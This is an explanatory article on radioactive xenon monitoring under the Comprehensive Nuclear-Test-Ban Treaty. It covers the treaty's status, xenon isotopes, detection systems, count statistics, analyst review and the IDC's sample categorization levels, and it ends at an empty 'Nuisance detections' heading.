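# Radioactive xenon from medical isotope plants and the categorization of radionuclide detections in nuclear test monitoring

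## Why a test-ban monitor looks for radioactive xenon

Radioxenon monitoring samples the air for four radioactive forms of xenon gas to detect nuclear explosions. It matters most for underground explosions, where rock can trap nearly all the other radioactive debris. The main difficulty is that plants making medical isotopes release the same gas during normal, legal operation, and monitoring stations routinely detect it.

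### The treaty and its network

The stations exist because of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 10 September 1996 and which opened for signature two weeks later. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, formally a preparatory commission, is responsible for the treaty and has nearly 300 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Under Article I, as given in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", to prevent one anywhere under its control, and to take no part in anyone else's. The ban covers nuclear explosions of any size, including explosions for peaceful purposes. It does not cover reactors and isotope plants, because the nuclear reactions they use do not cause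 an explosion.

The treaty is not yet in force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. The negotiators drew that list from the states that took part in the 1996 talks and had a power or research reactor at the time. Support for the treaty is close to universal. 188 states have signed, and Tonga became the 179th to ratify in July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). But the treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States (CTBTO, 2026). India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023.

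Nuclear testing has fallen steeply since the treaty was adopted, even though the treaty has no legal force. The CTBTO counts tests on 10 occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before, and only North Korea has tested in this century. This restraint is now less certain to last. The Associated Press article *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of already doing so, which both deny. A monitoring network is meant to check such accusations.

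The verification system must be working on the day the treaty takes effect, so the CTBTO has built most of it in advance and runs it provisionally. The network, called the International Monitoring System (IMS), will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete. Eighty of the stations sample the air for radioactive material. All 80 must be able to catch particles, and 40 must also measure xenon once the treaty is in force. The parties will then consider extending xenon measurement to the other 40.

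The xenon part of the network has taken longer to build. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had certified 73 of the 80 stations as meeting all technical and performance requirements, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Of the 40 planned xenon systems, 32 were installed and 26 of those were certified.

### Isotopes, half-lives and becquerels

Every xenon atom has 54 protons in its nucleus, but the number of neutrons varies. Atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. The number after an isotope's name is its total of protons and neutrons, so xenon-133 has 79 neutrons. Most of the xenon in air is stable. A radioactive isotope, or radionuclide, has an unstable nucleus that eventually decays and gives off radiation. The "m" in xenon-133m stands for metastable, meaning that the nucleus has the same particles as xenon-133 but carries extra energy it has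 not yet released.

Nobody can predict when a single radioactive atom will decay, but a large batch decays at a predictable rate. The half-life, *T*, is the time in which half of the batch decays, so a quarter is left after two half-lives and an eighth after three. The share left after a time *t* is 2^(−*t*/*T*).

Radioxenon comes from fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium or plutonium into two lighter ones. A neutron sets it off, and each split frees more neutrons that can split further nuclei. In a bomb this chain reaction is over in about a millionth of a second, while in a reactor the operators hold it steady for months. The fragments include many elements. Some are xenon from the start, and others, especially iodine, decay into xenon over the following hours and days.

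Test-ban analysts work with four xenon isotopes:

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 3 days | Left after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-131m | 11.9 days | 84% | 56% |
| Xenon-133 | 5.24 days | 67% | 27% |
| Xenon-133m | 2.19 days | 39% | 4% |
| Xenon-135 | 9.1 hours | 0.4% | practically none |

The last two columns are calculated from the half-lives alone and leave out any xenon that other fragments continue to produce. They still show roughly what happens to a release on its way to a station, which can take from one day to a few days. Little xenon-135 is left by the time a slow plume arrives. The other three isotopes last longer but decay at different rates, so the mixture changes as it ages.

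Half-lives of this order suit test monitoring rather well. The gas lasts long enough to cross a continent but decays too quickly to build up in the atmosphere from year to year, unlike krypton-85, another fission gas, which has a half-life of nearly 11 years.

Analysts express the amount of radioxenon in air as an activity concentration, the number of radioactive decays per second in a cubic metre. One decay per second is a becquerel, but the amounts are so small that analysts usually use thousandths of a becquerel, or millibecquerels, per cubic metre (mBq/m³). At 1 mBq/m³ of xenon-133, a cubic metre of air holds about 650 atoms of the isotope, and one decays about every 17 minutes. Fewer than 50 atoms of xenon-135 would have the same activity, because xenon-135 decays much faster.

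### Why seismic records are not enough

The rest of the network detects the blast itself. Seismic stations record shaking in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. Using their data, the CTBTO can send every signatory state the location, time, depth and magnitude of a suspected explosion within hours.

These records cannot reliably show whether an explosion was nuclear, as the CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis* acknowledges. A seismometer measures how the ground moved. From several such measurements, analysts can work out where the energy came from and often rule out an earthquake, but the ground moves in much the same way whether the energy came from plutonium or a large stack of chemical explosives. There is little practical doubt about a very large explosion, because nobody packs a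 hundred thousand tonnes of high explosive into a tunnel. The uncertainty matters for small explosions, which a state hoping to escape notice would presumably choose.

Fission products show that an explosion was nuclear, if they reach a detector. After an explosion in the open air, the solid ones stick to dust and travel with the wind, and a filter at a distant station can catch them. Shallow underground tests also throw out debris. A deep, well-sealed test releases no particles, but xenon can still escape because it is a noble gas and hardly ever reacts with anything. According to the CTBTO's *Radionuclide monitoring*, xenon does not attach itself to dust or debris, some of it seeps up through the rock into the air, and the wind may then carry it thousands of kilometres.

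Some of the xenon from an underground nuclear explosion may escape into the air. How much gets out depends on the rock and on how well the testers sealed the hole, and a station can detect the gas only if the wind carries it there. An explosion could therefore have been nuclear even if no station records any xenon.

Detecting radioactive xenon does not by itself prove that a nuclear test took place, so "smoking gun", the CTBTO's term for radioactive traces, is too strong for xenon. Isotope plants make medical isotopes, mainly molybdenum-99, by splitting uranium and separating the products, and some of the xenon this releases escapes through the plant's chimney. Nuclear explosions produce the same gas because they also split atoms. *Statistical Hypotheses and Associated Thresholds for CTBT-Relevant Nuclear Event Screening* (Liu, Kunkle and colleagues, 2024), written by CTBTO staff, attributes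 most of the activity that IMS stations measure to civil nuclear facilities. A plume from a plant can be mistaken for a test, and the changing background from many civil sources can hide the weak signal of a real one. Since 2008, the European Union has been funding a project to understand this background.

### Three questions about a sample

Liu and colleagues present the analysis as a chain of statistical tests. At each stage, the analyst starts with the ordinary explanation, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if it fits the measurements badly.

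A detector records some counts even when the sample contains no radioxenon, because there is a little natural radiation everywhere, and the number varies by chance from one measurement to the next. To decide whether a sample contains radioxenon, the analyst subtracts the expected background and compares the net count with a decision threshold. If the net count is above the threshold, the isotope is considered detected.

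The second question is whether the amount of xenon is unusual for the station or could be part of its normal background. This background varies greatly between stations. A station that is often downwind of an isotope plant detects xenon regularly, while one on a remote island may hardly detect it at all. The analyst therefore compares the sample with the station's own record, such as its samples from the previous 365 days, and derives an abnormal threshold from that record. The answers to the two questions determine which of three levels the sample is assigned to.

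An unusual concentration of radioactive xenon is not suspicious by itself, because a plant that has just started up or a rare wind will also produce concentrations that a station has not recorded in the past year. At a station that often detects xenon from other sources, a faint plume from a real test may produce only ordinary concentrations. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the last question to samples with ordinary concentrations as well as to those with unusual ones.

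To judge whether an explosion explains a sample better than a civil source, the analyst first assumes that the xenon came from a nuclear facility, then looks for evidence against that in the isotope ratios. An isotope ratio is the activity of one isotope divided by that of another in the same sample. Explosions and civil facilities can produce different ratios. Wind doesn't change these ratios because it dilutes all four isotopes equally, but radioactive decay does, which causes much of the difficulty in identifying the source.

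Liu and colleagues discuss three samples from the Japanese station RN38 that analysts have linked to North Korea's 2013 nuclear test. The ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m in these samples was between 0.1 and 1, well within the station's normal range, so the ratio alone gave no reason to suspect a bomb. But the concentrations of the two isotopes, taken together, were outside the station's usual background.

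### Who makes the judgement

All this analysis takes place at the International Data Centre (IDC), the CTBTO's office in Vienna that receives the stations' data. Software processes each measurement, human analysts review the result, and the IDC sends both raw data and reports to the member states. It does not announce that a state has tested a weapon, because the treaty's protocol leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the states. The IDC's standard screening therefore aims only to set aside events that look natural, or man-made but not nuclear, and leaves the rest for governments to assess.

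Besides issuing standard reports, the IDC will, on request, help a state identify the source of a particular event and will apply that state's own screening criteria to IDC reports. The results count as the work of the state that asked for them.

The *Summary of activities in 2023* from Belgium's national data centre (NDC.be) records six xenon samples from that year with either an abnormally high detection or an abnormal isotope ratio. The Belgian analysts concluded that all six most likely came from the worldwide civil background, since they found no clear sign of a nuclear explosion. That conclusion is sensible, but it rests on the lack of evidence for a test rather than on tracing each sample to a known plant.

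Many governments have no such team. Since 2022 the CTBTO has run a programme to give every signatory the means to interpret the data itself, and by the end of 2025 it had helped 17 states set up or revive a national data centre. States that do have the expertise may still disagree about a sample. To settle such a disagreement, the treaty allows an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres around the suspected site, but no state can request one until the treaty enters into force.

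## From air sample to xenon concentration: automatic analysis and analyst review

The xenon figures that governments receive from the IDC are based on measurements of very small amounts of gas. A cubic metre of air holds about 0.09 millilitres of xenon. At 1 mBq/m³, it contains about 650 atoms of xenon-133, mixed with about two billion billion stable xenon atoms. Chemical methods cannot separate them, because isotopes of one element react alike. A station therefore extracts all the xenon it can and counts the radioactive atoms as they decay in a detector.

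### Getting the xenon out of the air

The Swedish SAUNA II, used at many IMS stations, draws in about 12 cubic metres of air over 12 hours. The machine dries the air and passes it over an adsorbent, a porous material to which xenon clings more strongly than nitrogen or oxygen. It then drives off the xenon and purifies it. Radon, a radioactive noble gas that seeps from the ground, follows much the same route, so the machine has to separate it from the xenon. After some six hours of processing, about a millilitre of xenon reaches the detector cell, mixed with a little helium or nitrogen. The detector then counts for 12 hours. Cooper, Auer and colleagues (2019), in *Radioxenon net count calculations revisited*, give these times as typical.

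The system calculates the volume of air from the stable xenon it has collected, not from a flow meter reading. It divides the amount of stable xenon by xenon's known share of air, 87 parts per billion. If a trap loses a tenth of the xenon, the calculated volume and the number of radioactive atoms both fall by a tenth, so the concentration stays the same.

### Counting gamma rays alone or with electrons

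A decaying xenon atom emits several kinds of radiation. Gamma rays come from the nucleus and X-rays from the electrons around it, and both are photons. Xenon-133 and xenon-135 also emit a beta particle, a fast electron from the nucleus that can have any energy up to a maximum. The two metastable isotopes usually release their extra energy by ejecting one of the atom's own electrons, called a conversion electron, which always has nearly the same energy. Below, energies are in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and percentages are the share of decays that produce each signal.

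| Isotope | Main gamma ray | X-ray near 30 keV | Main electron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-131m | 164 keV (2%) | 54% | conversion electron, 129 keV (61%) |
| Xenon-133m | 233 keV (10%) | 56% | conversion electron, 199 keV (64%) |
| Xenon-133 | 81 keV (37%) | 48% | beta particle, up to 346 keV (99%) |
| Xenon-135 | 250 keV (90%) | 5% | beta particle, up to 905 keV (96%) |

The original French system, SPALAX, counts only photons, using a germanium crystal that measures their energy very precisely. This works well for xenon-133 and xenon-135 but poorly for xenon-131m, because 98% of its decays produce no gamma ray.

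SAUNA II uses beta-gamma coincidence counting instead. The gas sits in a plastic cell that flashes when an electron hits it, surrounded by a sodium iodide crystal that flashes when a photon hits it. The electronics keep only the events in which both flash at the same moment. Stray radiation seldom triggers both, so the background falls sharply. The system can also use the X-rays and conversion electrons that more than half of all metastable decays produce. However, plastic and sodium iodide measure energy much less precisely than germanium.

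Newer systems are designed to improve on both approaches. SPALAX New Generation keeps the germanium crystal and adds silicon detectors for the electrons. Le Petit, Cagniant and colleagues (2013), in *Innovative concept for a major breakthrough in atmospheric radioactive xenon detection*, tested a prototype of the silicon cell with a sodium iodide crystal. The prototype's smallest detectable activity was about 70 times lower than the old SPALAX's for xenon-131m and about 30 times lower for xenon-133m.

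The table below gives detection limits, the lowest concentrations that a system should detect reliably. The figures for the older systems come from Le Petit and colleagues. Those for the newer systems come from their makers, in Karlsson's *Lessons learned SAUNA III*, Cegelec Defense's *SPALAX NG* (2023) and Teledyne Brown Engineering's *Xenon International*.

| System | Air collection | Limit for xenon-133 (mBq/m³) | Limit for xenon-135 (mBq/m³) |
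|---|---|---|---|
| SAUNA II | 12 hours | about 0.1 | about 0.5 |
| SPALAX | 24 hours | about 0.1 | about 0.5 |
| SAUNA III | 6 hours | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| SPALAX New Generation | 8 hours | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Xenon International | 6 hours | 0.15 | 0.5 |

The new systems' nominal detection limits for xenon-133 are slightly worse than those of the older systems. But the new systems reach them in a quarter to half the time, mostly by processing more air. SAUNA III, for example, takes in about 40 cubic metres every six hours. The new systems also reach detection limits of 0.15 to 0.2 mBq/m³ for both metastable isotopes.

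Shorter sampling helps because a plume may pass a station in a few hours, and a day-long sample then dilutes it with clean air. Le Petit and colleagues simulated a one-hour release from the North Korean test site, carried by the real winds of March 2012 to the Japanese station at Takasaki. Samples of under 12 hours gave peak concentrations up to about three times as high as those from 24-hour samples. This was a single case, and shorter sampling would help less with a slow, spread-out plume.

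Karlsson, who works for the manufacturer, reports that the IMS had five SAUNA III units by September 2025 and that early faults included worn pumps, corroded drains and software crashes.

### From counts to a concentration

Each measurement arrives in Vienna as a spectrum, a record of how many events the detector registered at each energy. For beta-gamma systems, the spectrum is a two-dimensional grid with electron energy on one axis and photon energy on the other. The IDC's software then applies the same steps to every sample.

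Analysis begins with calibration, which establishes how the height of the detector's electrical pulses corresponds to energy. Before each sample, the station checks this scale against a long-lived source such as caesium-137. If the scale has drifted, events from xenon-133 appear in the wrong part of the grid. The software also needs the detector's efficiency, the share of electrons and photons it detects. Technicians measure this with small amounts of radioactive xenon, usually xenon-131m and xenon-133. Xenon-135 decays too fast to ship easily, so for SAUNA systems the efficiency for that isotope comes from a simulation, as Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues explain in *Is there a potential for further enhancing IDC spectrum analysis methods*.

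Next the software adds up the counts in fixed rectangles on the grid, called regions of interest. Xenon International uses seven and SAUNA II uses ten. One region covers photons around 250 keV for xenon-135, and another covers photons around 81 keV for xenon-133. All four isotopes emit X-rays near 30 keV, so the software divides events there by electron energy, using roughly 90 to 164 keV for xenon-131m and 165 to 238 keV for xenon-133m. Another region, around 352 keV, detects lead-214, which forms when radon decays.

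The older SPALAX records no electron signal, so the software looks for peaks in the photon spectrum. It fits the gamma and X-ray peaks of all four isotopes at once and takes the combination that best matches all the peaks.

Most counts in a region may have nothing to do with the isotope in question. For beta-gamma systems the software therefore calculates

net counts = gross counts − background − interference − memory

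Background is what the detector records with no radioactive gas in it. Interference is what other isotopes in the sample contribute. To measure interference, technicians fill the cell with, for example, nearly pure xenon-133 and note how many counts appear in the xenon-131m region for every 100 in the main xenon-133 region. The software later scales that ratio to each sample. Memory is the xenon left over from the previous sample, a little of which the plastic absorbs. Cooper and colleagues put it at about 3% for ordinary plastic cells, sometimes as much as 10%, and below 0.1% for cells coated with aluminium oxide.

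Identification is relatively simple because there are only four candidate isotopes, and the software only has to compare the net counts of each with the decision threshold. In other radiation work, an unknown peak may belong to any of dozens of isotopes.

The last step converts net counts *N* into an activity concentration *C*:

*C* = *N* / (*E* × *V*) × λ*t*₁ / (1 − e^(−λ*t*₁)) × e^(λ*t*₂) × λ / (1 − e^(−λ*t*₃))

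*V* is the volume of air, and *E* is the share of decays that are counted in the region, which combines the detector's efficiencies with the percentages in the first table. The decay constant λ is 0.693 divided by the half-life, and *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the collection, processing and counting times. The three decay terms, read from right to left, convert the number of decays during counting into the activity when counting began, then correct for decay during processing and then during collection.

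Suppose the air contained 1 mBq/m³ of xenon-133 throughout a 12-hour SAUNA II sample. The system would collect 12 mBq from 12 cubic metres of air, and about 11.2 mBq would remain when counting starts. About 470 decays would occur during 12 hours of counting. With typical efficiencies, the detector would register about 18% of them in the 81 keV region, or 85 counts. The same concentration of xenon-135 would produce only about 140 decays, because more than half of it would decay before counting starts.

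The formula is correct only if the concentration stayed constant during collection, and it seldom does when a plume passes. A puff of xenon-135 that arrives in the first hour of a 12-hour sample leaves less than half as much activity as the same puff arriving in the last hour, but the formula applies the same correction to both. Cooper and colleagues suggest also reporting the activity at the start of counting, so that analysts can combine it with weather data and make their own assumption about the plume.

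### How many counts make a detection

The decision threshold depends on how much the background varies by chance. If the background averages *B* counts, its standard deviation is √*B*, so counts with an average of 100 typically vary by about 10 either way.

The IDC's rule goes back to formulas that the chemist Lloyd Currie published in 1968. In the simplest case the detector counts a sample and a background for equally long, and each has an average of *B* because the sample contains no xenon. The net count is then zero on average. The scatter of both measurements goes into the difference, so its standard deviation is √(*B* + *B*), or √(2*B*). A normal distribution exceeds its average by more than 1.645 standard deviations only 5% of the time. Accepting 5% false detections therefore gives

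decision threshold = 1.645 × √(2*B*) = 2.33 √*B*

With 100 background counts the threshold is 23.3, so it takes about 23 net counts to declare a detection.

A sample whose true signal is exactly 23 counts would still fall below the threshold about half the time. The detection limit *D* is the true signal that the analysis misses only 5% of the time, so it has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The scatter is now a little larger, √(*D* + 2*B*), because the signal fluctuates as well. Solving for *D* gives

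detection limit = 2.71 + 4.65 √*B*

For 100 background counts this is 49.2, so the station will detect a signal of about 49 net counts 19 times out of 20. The 85 counts in the example above would be a clear detection.

Actual backgrounds are often lower. Kalinowski and colleagues report an average of 26.5 counts in the main xenon-133 region of one SAUNA III detector, which gives a threshold of 12 counts and a detection limit of 27. With the efficiencies used above and a six-hour measurement, 27 counts from 40 cubic metres of air correspond to about 0.2 mBq/m³, the same as the manufacturer's figure.

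The threshold is for judging a result, while the detection limit describes the equipment before anyone takes a sample. An analyst who dismisses every result below the detection limit will too often conclude that xenon is absent when it is present, a mistake that ISO 11929, the international standard for such measurements, specifically warns against.

A 5% error rate also allows many false detections. A station that samples air containing no radioxenon every 12 hours should report about 36 false detections of each isotope a year, and one that samples every six hours about 73. For particle samples, the IDC uses a much lower false detection risk of 0.001% per peak.

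In practice, the false-positive rate for xenon has been higher than 5%. Cooper and colleagues found more detections than the statistics predict. One reason is that the regions for the metastable isotopes hold very few background counts, on average 2.2 and 2.8 in the SAUNA III detector, and the normal distribution is a poor approximation at such small numbers. Another is that the memory or interference term being subtracted can be negative by chance. Subtracting it then raises the net count, and in the IDC's equations it can also lower the threshold, so noise can be counted as a xenon detection.

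Kalinowski and colleagues reprocessed 967 pairs of sample and memory measurements from Takasaki. Always subtracting the memory term produced more detections of the metastable isotopes than leaving it out, which makes no physical sense. Detections fell a lot once they stopped net counts from going below zero. The IDC changed its equations in 2018 and got fewer metastable detections, though the thresholds can still be too low or too high when counts are low.

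### What the analyst changes

The software issues its results as an Automatic Radionuclide Report. An analyst then checks the spectrum, corrects any errors and releases a Reviewed Radionuclide Report. Gheddou and Kalinowski (2019), in *Trends in Worldwide Background of CTBT-Relevant Xenon Isotopes Based on IMS Data*, write that IDC analysts did this daily for all 25 xenon systems certified at the time. Both reports assign the sample to a level.

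Matthews and Schulze reprint a complete reviewed report in *The radionuclide monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organisation*. It covers a particle sample collected in New Zealand in the last days of 2000. The software found 27 peaks and matched 24 of them to isotopes, all natural. The report then lists five quality checks, including air flow, the sharpness of a beryllium-7 peak and drift in the energy scale. It ends with a section for peaks or isotopes the analyst added or removed, but the analyst made no changes to this sample's results.

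With xenon, the judgement is more often about a few counts. At the older SPALAX stations, for instance, a small bump in the spectrum near 233 keV can lead the software to report xenon-133m. The fit must also account for the shared X-rays near 30 keV, so it then compensates with a negative amount of xenon-131m, which is impossible. Since 2017, analysts have had a second program that recalculates such samples in four other ways, one of which ignores the X-rays.

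The best figures on how much analyst review changes the automatic results come from particle samples. In *Results of the Automated and Interactive Radionuclide Reports comparison*, Stasic and Laban compared the IDC's reports on 214 samples with those of national data centres in a 2024 exercise. Their reference for each sample was the set of treaty-relevant isotopes that at least half of the national reports on it had identified.

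| IDC report | Matched the reference | Missed | Not in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 13 | 21 | 98 |
| Reviewed | 13 | 0 | 62 |

Stasic and Laban express this as a rise in the true positive rate from 38.2% to 100%. The rate rose because the reference shrank, from 34 isotopes in the national centres' automatic reports to 13 in their reviewed ones. The IDC matched 13 identifications both times, so the counts do not support the idea that analysts recovered 21 isotopes the software had missed. The visible effect of review at the IDC was to reduce total identifications from 111 to 75.

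The false positive rates, 0.6% and 0.4%, also need careful interpretation. They are low because the denominator counts all 82 relevant isotopes in each of the 214 samples, and nearly all of these were absent. Of the 75 isotopes in the reviewed reports, 62 were not in the reference. Some of these may well be real, since the IDC and the national centres use different settings and nobody knew what the samples contained. Stasic and Laban acknowledge this and would prefer to repeat the test with synthetic spectra. The exercise also covered xenon samples, but their comparison excludes them.

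### Radon, overlapping isotopes and unexpected ones

Radon is the oldest source of interference. The purification stage can cut it by a factor of more than 100,000, but Cooper and colleagues still consider the remainder too large to ignore. Its decay products, lead-214 and bismuth-214, add counts across the whole grid. Lead-214 emits X-rays between 75 and 90 keV, which overlap with the gamma ray of xenon-133, and gamma rays at 242 and 295 keV, close to that of xenon-135. The software estimates the radon from the 352 keV region and subtracts its contribution from the other regions, which adds uncertainty to every other result.

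The two metastable isotopes are harder to tell apart. Their X-rays have the same energy, so only their conversion electrons distinguish them, at 129 and 199 keV. A plastic detector spreads the 129 keV line over about 39 keV, so part of one isotope's signal falls in the other's region. Xenon-133 adds to the problem because its beta particles come with similar X-rays and cover both regions. In 2019 neither the seven-region nor the ten-region method corrected for the counts that the metastable isotopes add to each other's regions, and laboratory tests showed that this omission inflated the reported activities.

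Silicon narrows the 129 keV line to 13 keV or less and retains almost no xenon from one sample to the next. But silicon cells detect only about half to two-thirds of the electrons, and Cooper and colleagues doubt how well such delicate parts will last at remote stations.

The third difficulty comes from better equipment. Hayes, Cooper and colleagues (2021) report in *Xenon International Acceptance Test Phase 1* that Xenon International routinely detected xenon-125, xenon-127 and xenon-129m during six months of acceptance tests. No IMS station had recorded these isotopes before. They form when neutrons strike the stable xenon in ordinary air, for example near a reactor. Researchers also release xenon-127 on purpose. Goodwin describes an underground chemical explosion in the United States for which the experimenters put about 37 billion becquerels of it into the cavity as a substitute for the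 xenon from a nuclear test.

Software that models only four isotopes may wrongly attribute the extra counts to one of them. Cooper and colleagues propose an additional subtraction term for such contaminants. An analyst can also split the count into shorter periods and see how fast the signal fades. In a day, a real xenon-133m signal loses more than a quarter of its strength, while a signal from xenon-127, which has a half-life of 36 days, barely changes.

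### Checking the stations

To find errors that routine analysis cannot detect, the CTBTO sends stations small vials of radioactive xenon with certified contents. The operator injects the gas into the air inlet during a normal cycle. The station measures it, and the bottled sample then goes to a laboratory for a second measurement.

Wernsperger, Plenteda and colleagues describe the 2019 round in *Implementation of a QA/QC programme for noble gas monitoring*. At the Australian station AUX04, the station and laboratory results for xenon-133 differed by 18%, which is within the combined uncertainty. At the Norwegian station NOX49, the station's xenon-133 result was more than twice the laboratory's, and its xenon-131m result was more than four times as high. The discrepancy helped reveal a broken pipe in the unit that bottles samples after counting. The break had caused gas from several samples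 to collect together. The bottles took nearly eight days on average to reach a laboratory, far too long for any xenon-135 to remain.

Ordinary samples are a more realistic test because their concentrations are low. In *Laboratory measurements of radioxenon samples from an IMS station*, Söderström, Aldener and Fritioff (2025) re-measured 91 samples from the SAUNA III in Stockholm. They counted each sample for about 11 hours instead of six, with heavier lead shielding.

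| Isotope | Detected at the station | Detected in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-133 | 82 | 85 |
| Xenon-131m | 27 | 44 |
| Xenon-133m | 21 | 9 |
| Xenon-135 | 11 | 15 |

The xenon-133 results agreed to within 2%. For xenon-131m, the laboratory found 17 more detections and 25% higher activities. Söderström and colleagues traced much of the difference to the station's correction for xenon-133. Lowering that correction factor by 6% reduced the difference to 10%. This small change has a large effect because the samples contain little xenon-131m and the correction subtracts a large part of the counts in its region. The error carries over directly to any isotope ratio that uses xenon-131m.

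Many of the detections in the last two rows of the table look like noise. None in either row reached the detection limit, at the station or in the laboratory. Chance alone should produce four or five false detections in 91 samples. Some of the 21 xenon-133m detections may have been genuine, with the xenon decaying before the second count. But decay cannot explain why the laboratory found xenon-135 more often than the station did, since less than 3% of it is left after two days.

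### Machine learning

Several groups are now training software on spectra that experts have already analysed. The most detailed recent test, by Emmons, Truax and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP*, used about 1,600 germanium spectra from nuclear forensics, covering 65 isotopes. Their best model, a set of decision trees, correctly found 96% of the isotopes present, the same as a standard commercial program. But it produced fewer false alarms, with 98% of its identifications correct, compared with 75% of the program's. The model had learned to use context. For example, it was more likely to identify niobium-97 when the spectrum also showed zirconium-97, which decays into niobium-97.

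On 123 newer spectra it had not seen, the model still made far fewer false identifications than the commercial program, but it found 92% of the isotopes, compared with the program's 97%. That is not clearly a good trade for test-ban monitoring, because missing an isotope may be worse than making a false identification that an analyst can delete. The model also did worse on isotopes that were rare in its training data, and data on debris from nuclear tests are very rare. It also relied on peaks that analysts had already fitted by hand.

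Xenon analysis is different because there are only four candidate isotopes. Identifying them is easier than estimating their amounts, and most of the errors described above are errors of amount. In *Comparative study of machine learning and statistical methods for automatic identification* (2025), Phan, Bobin and colleagues tested both kinds of method on simulated gamma spectra. They found that a statistical method, which splits the spectrum into the known patterns of each isotope, estimated amounts more accurately than machine learning did.

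*Global and automatic analysis of radioxenons in beta-gamma spectrum* (Paradis, Mano and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for xenon itself, which uses the whole beta-gamma grid instead of a few rectangles. The method has lowered detection limits on a detector that measures electrons precisely, and the team is now testing it on a model of the less precise detectors. In *Beta-Gamma coincidence radioxenon spectra classification using the convolution neural network (CNN) technique*, Azimi, Afarideh and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to classify xenon beta-gamma spectra.

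Machine learning may be more immediately useful for pointing analysts to odd samples. *Particulate Filters from the IMS Based on Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 200,000 particle spectra that identifies a spectrum's station with 95% accuracy, averaged over the stations. A spectrum that the model assigns to the wrong station is unusual, perhaps because of what was in the air or a detector that has started to fail, and an analyst would want to look at it in either case.

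## Sorting samples into levels

Once the IDC knows which isotopes a sample contains and how much of each, it assigns the sample to a level. The levels help analysts and governments decide what to look at first. Particle stations alone sent in about 20,000 samples in 2014, far more than anyone could investigate one by one. Particle samples get a number from 1 to 5 and xenon samples a letter from A to C. In both schemes, the level depends on whether the sample contains isotopes that a nuclear explosion can produce and whether the amounts are unusual for that station, but it does not depend on where the isotopes came from.

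### Levels 1 to 5 for particles

A particle filter always picks up natural radioactivity, mostly radon decay products and beryllium-7, which cosmic rays produce high in the atmosphere. To separate these from possible bomb debris, the IDC uses a list of isotopes relevant to the treaty. Liu and colleagues count 84 of them. Some are fission products, such as barium-140, iodine-131 and caesium-137. The others are activation products, which form when neutrons from an explosion strike the material around it.

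The report that Matthews and Schulze reprint briefly defines all five levels. The exact condition for Level 5 is in *Enhancements to the CTBTO IDC radionuclide processing pipeline for particulate samples*, a set of slides by CTBTO staff members Gheddou, Kalinowski and Tomuta (2017).

| Level | What the sample contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only natural isotopes, in usual amounts | Beryllium-7 and lead-212 on an ordinary day |
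| 2 | Only natural isotopes, with an unusual amount of at least one | Lead-212 far above the station's normal range |
| 3 | A relevant isotope, in an amount typical for the station | Caesium-137 from the 1986 Chornobyl accident at a European station |
| 4 | An unusual amount of a relevant isotope, without meeting the condition for Level 5 | Iodine-131 from a hospital at a station that seldom records it |
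| 5 | Unusual amounts of several relevant isotopes, at least one of them a fission product | Iodine-131 and caesium-137 together after a reactor accident |

The New Zealand sample from the end of 2000 is a clear example of Level 1. It contained about 3.3 mBq/m³ each of beryllium-7 and lead-212, and none of the radionuclides on the list. The station could have detected caesium-137 at a concentration about 2,000 times lower.

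Under the Level 5 rule, a sample with a single fission product on its own stays at Level 4, however much of it there is. A sample with two unusual activation products and no fission product also stays at Level 4.

The difference between Levels 3 and 4 depends on what counts as typical. According to PNNL's *Examining Nuisance Aerosol Detections in Light of the Origin of the Screening* (2022), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, the IDC decides this with an exponentially weighted moving average. This is a running average in which recent samples count most. After each sample, the software calculates

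new average = *w* × latest value + (1 − *w*) × old average

where *w* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If *w* were 0.1, a sample from ten samples ago would have about a third of the latest sample's weight, and one from 30 samples ago about 4%. An isotope that keeps turning up raises the average, until an amount that once put a sample in Level 4 puts it in Level 3.

In 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident, stations detected caesium-137 nearly 2,300 times, compared with about 300 times in an ordinary year. About 1,600 of those detections counted as typical because the stations had recorded so much caesium in the preceding days and weeks. This spared analysts a good deal of work on an accident they already knew about, though almost 700 detections still counted as unusual. The high recent readings also meant that caesium from any other source would have needed a higher concentration to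 count as unusual.

According to PNNL, policymakers chose the list of isotopes, the five levels and the use of a moving average. The IDC sets the constants in the average and decides how strong a gamma peak must be to count as a detection. A change in any of these can alter the number of Level 4 and Level 5 samples even if the radioactivity in the air stays the same.

### What a Level 5 result sets off

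A Level 5 sample goes automatically to two of the network's 16 laboratories, according to the CTBTO. Each laboratory tests half of the sample with more sensitive equipment to check that the isotopes are present and to measure the amounts more accurately. The first analysis of a sample takes 24 hours, and the laboratories' work can take seven days.

Such samples are a small part of the laboratories' work. Of 3,876 laboratory results that CTBTO staff compared with the IDC's in 2025, only 176 came from high-priority samples, which include Level 5 samples. The rest came from routine quality checks.

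Level 4 samples do not get this automatic second measurement. That may be a gap, because a small leak from an underground test might release only one detectable particle isotope. It would probably be a form of iodine, which escapes from rock more easily than most fission products. The scheme works best for an explosion in the open air, which would scatter dozens of relevant isotopes.

### Nuisance detections

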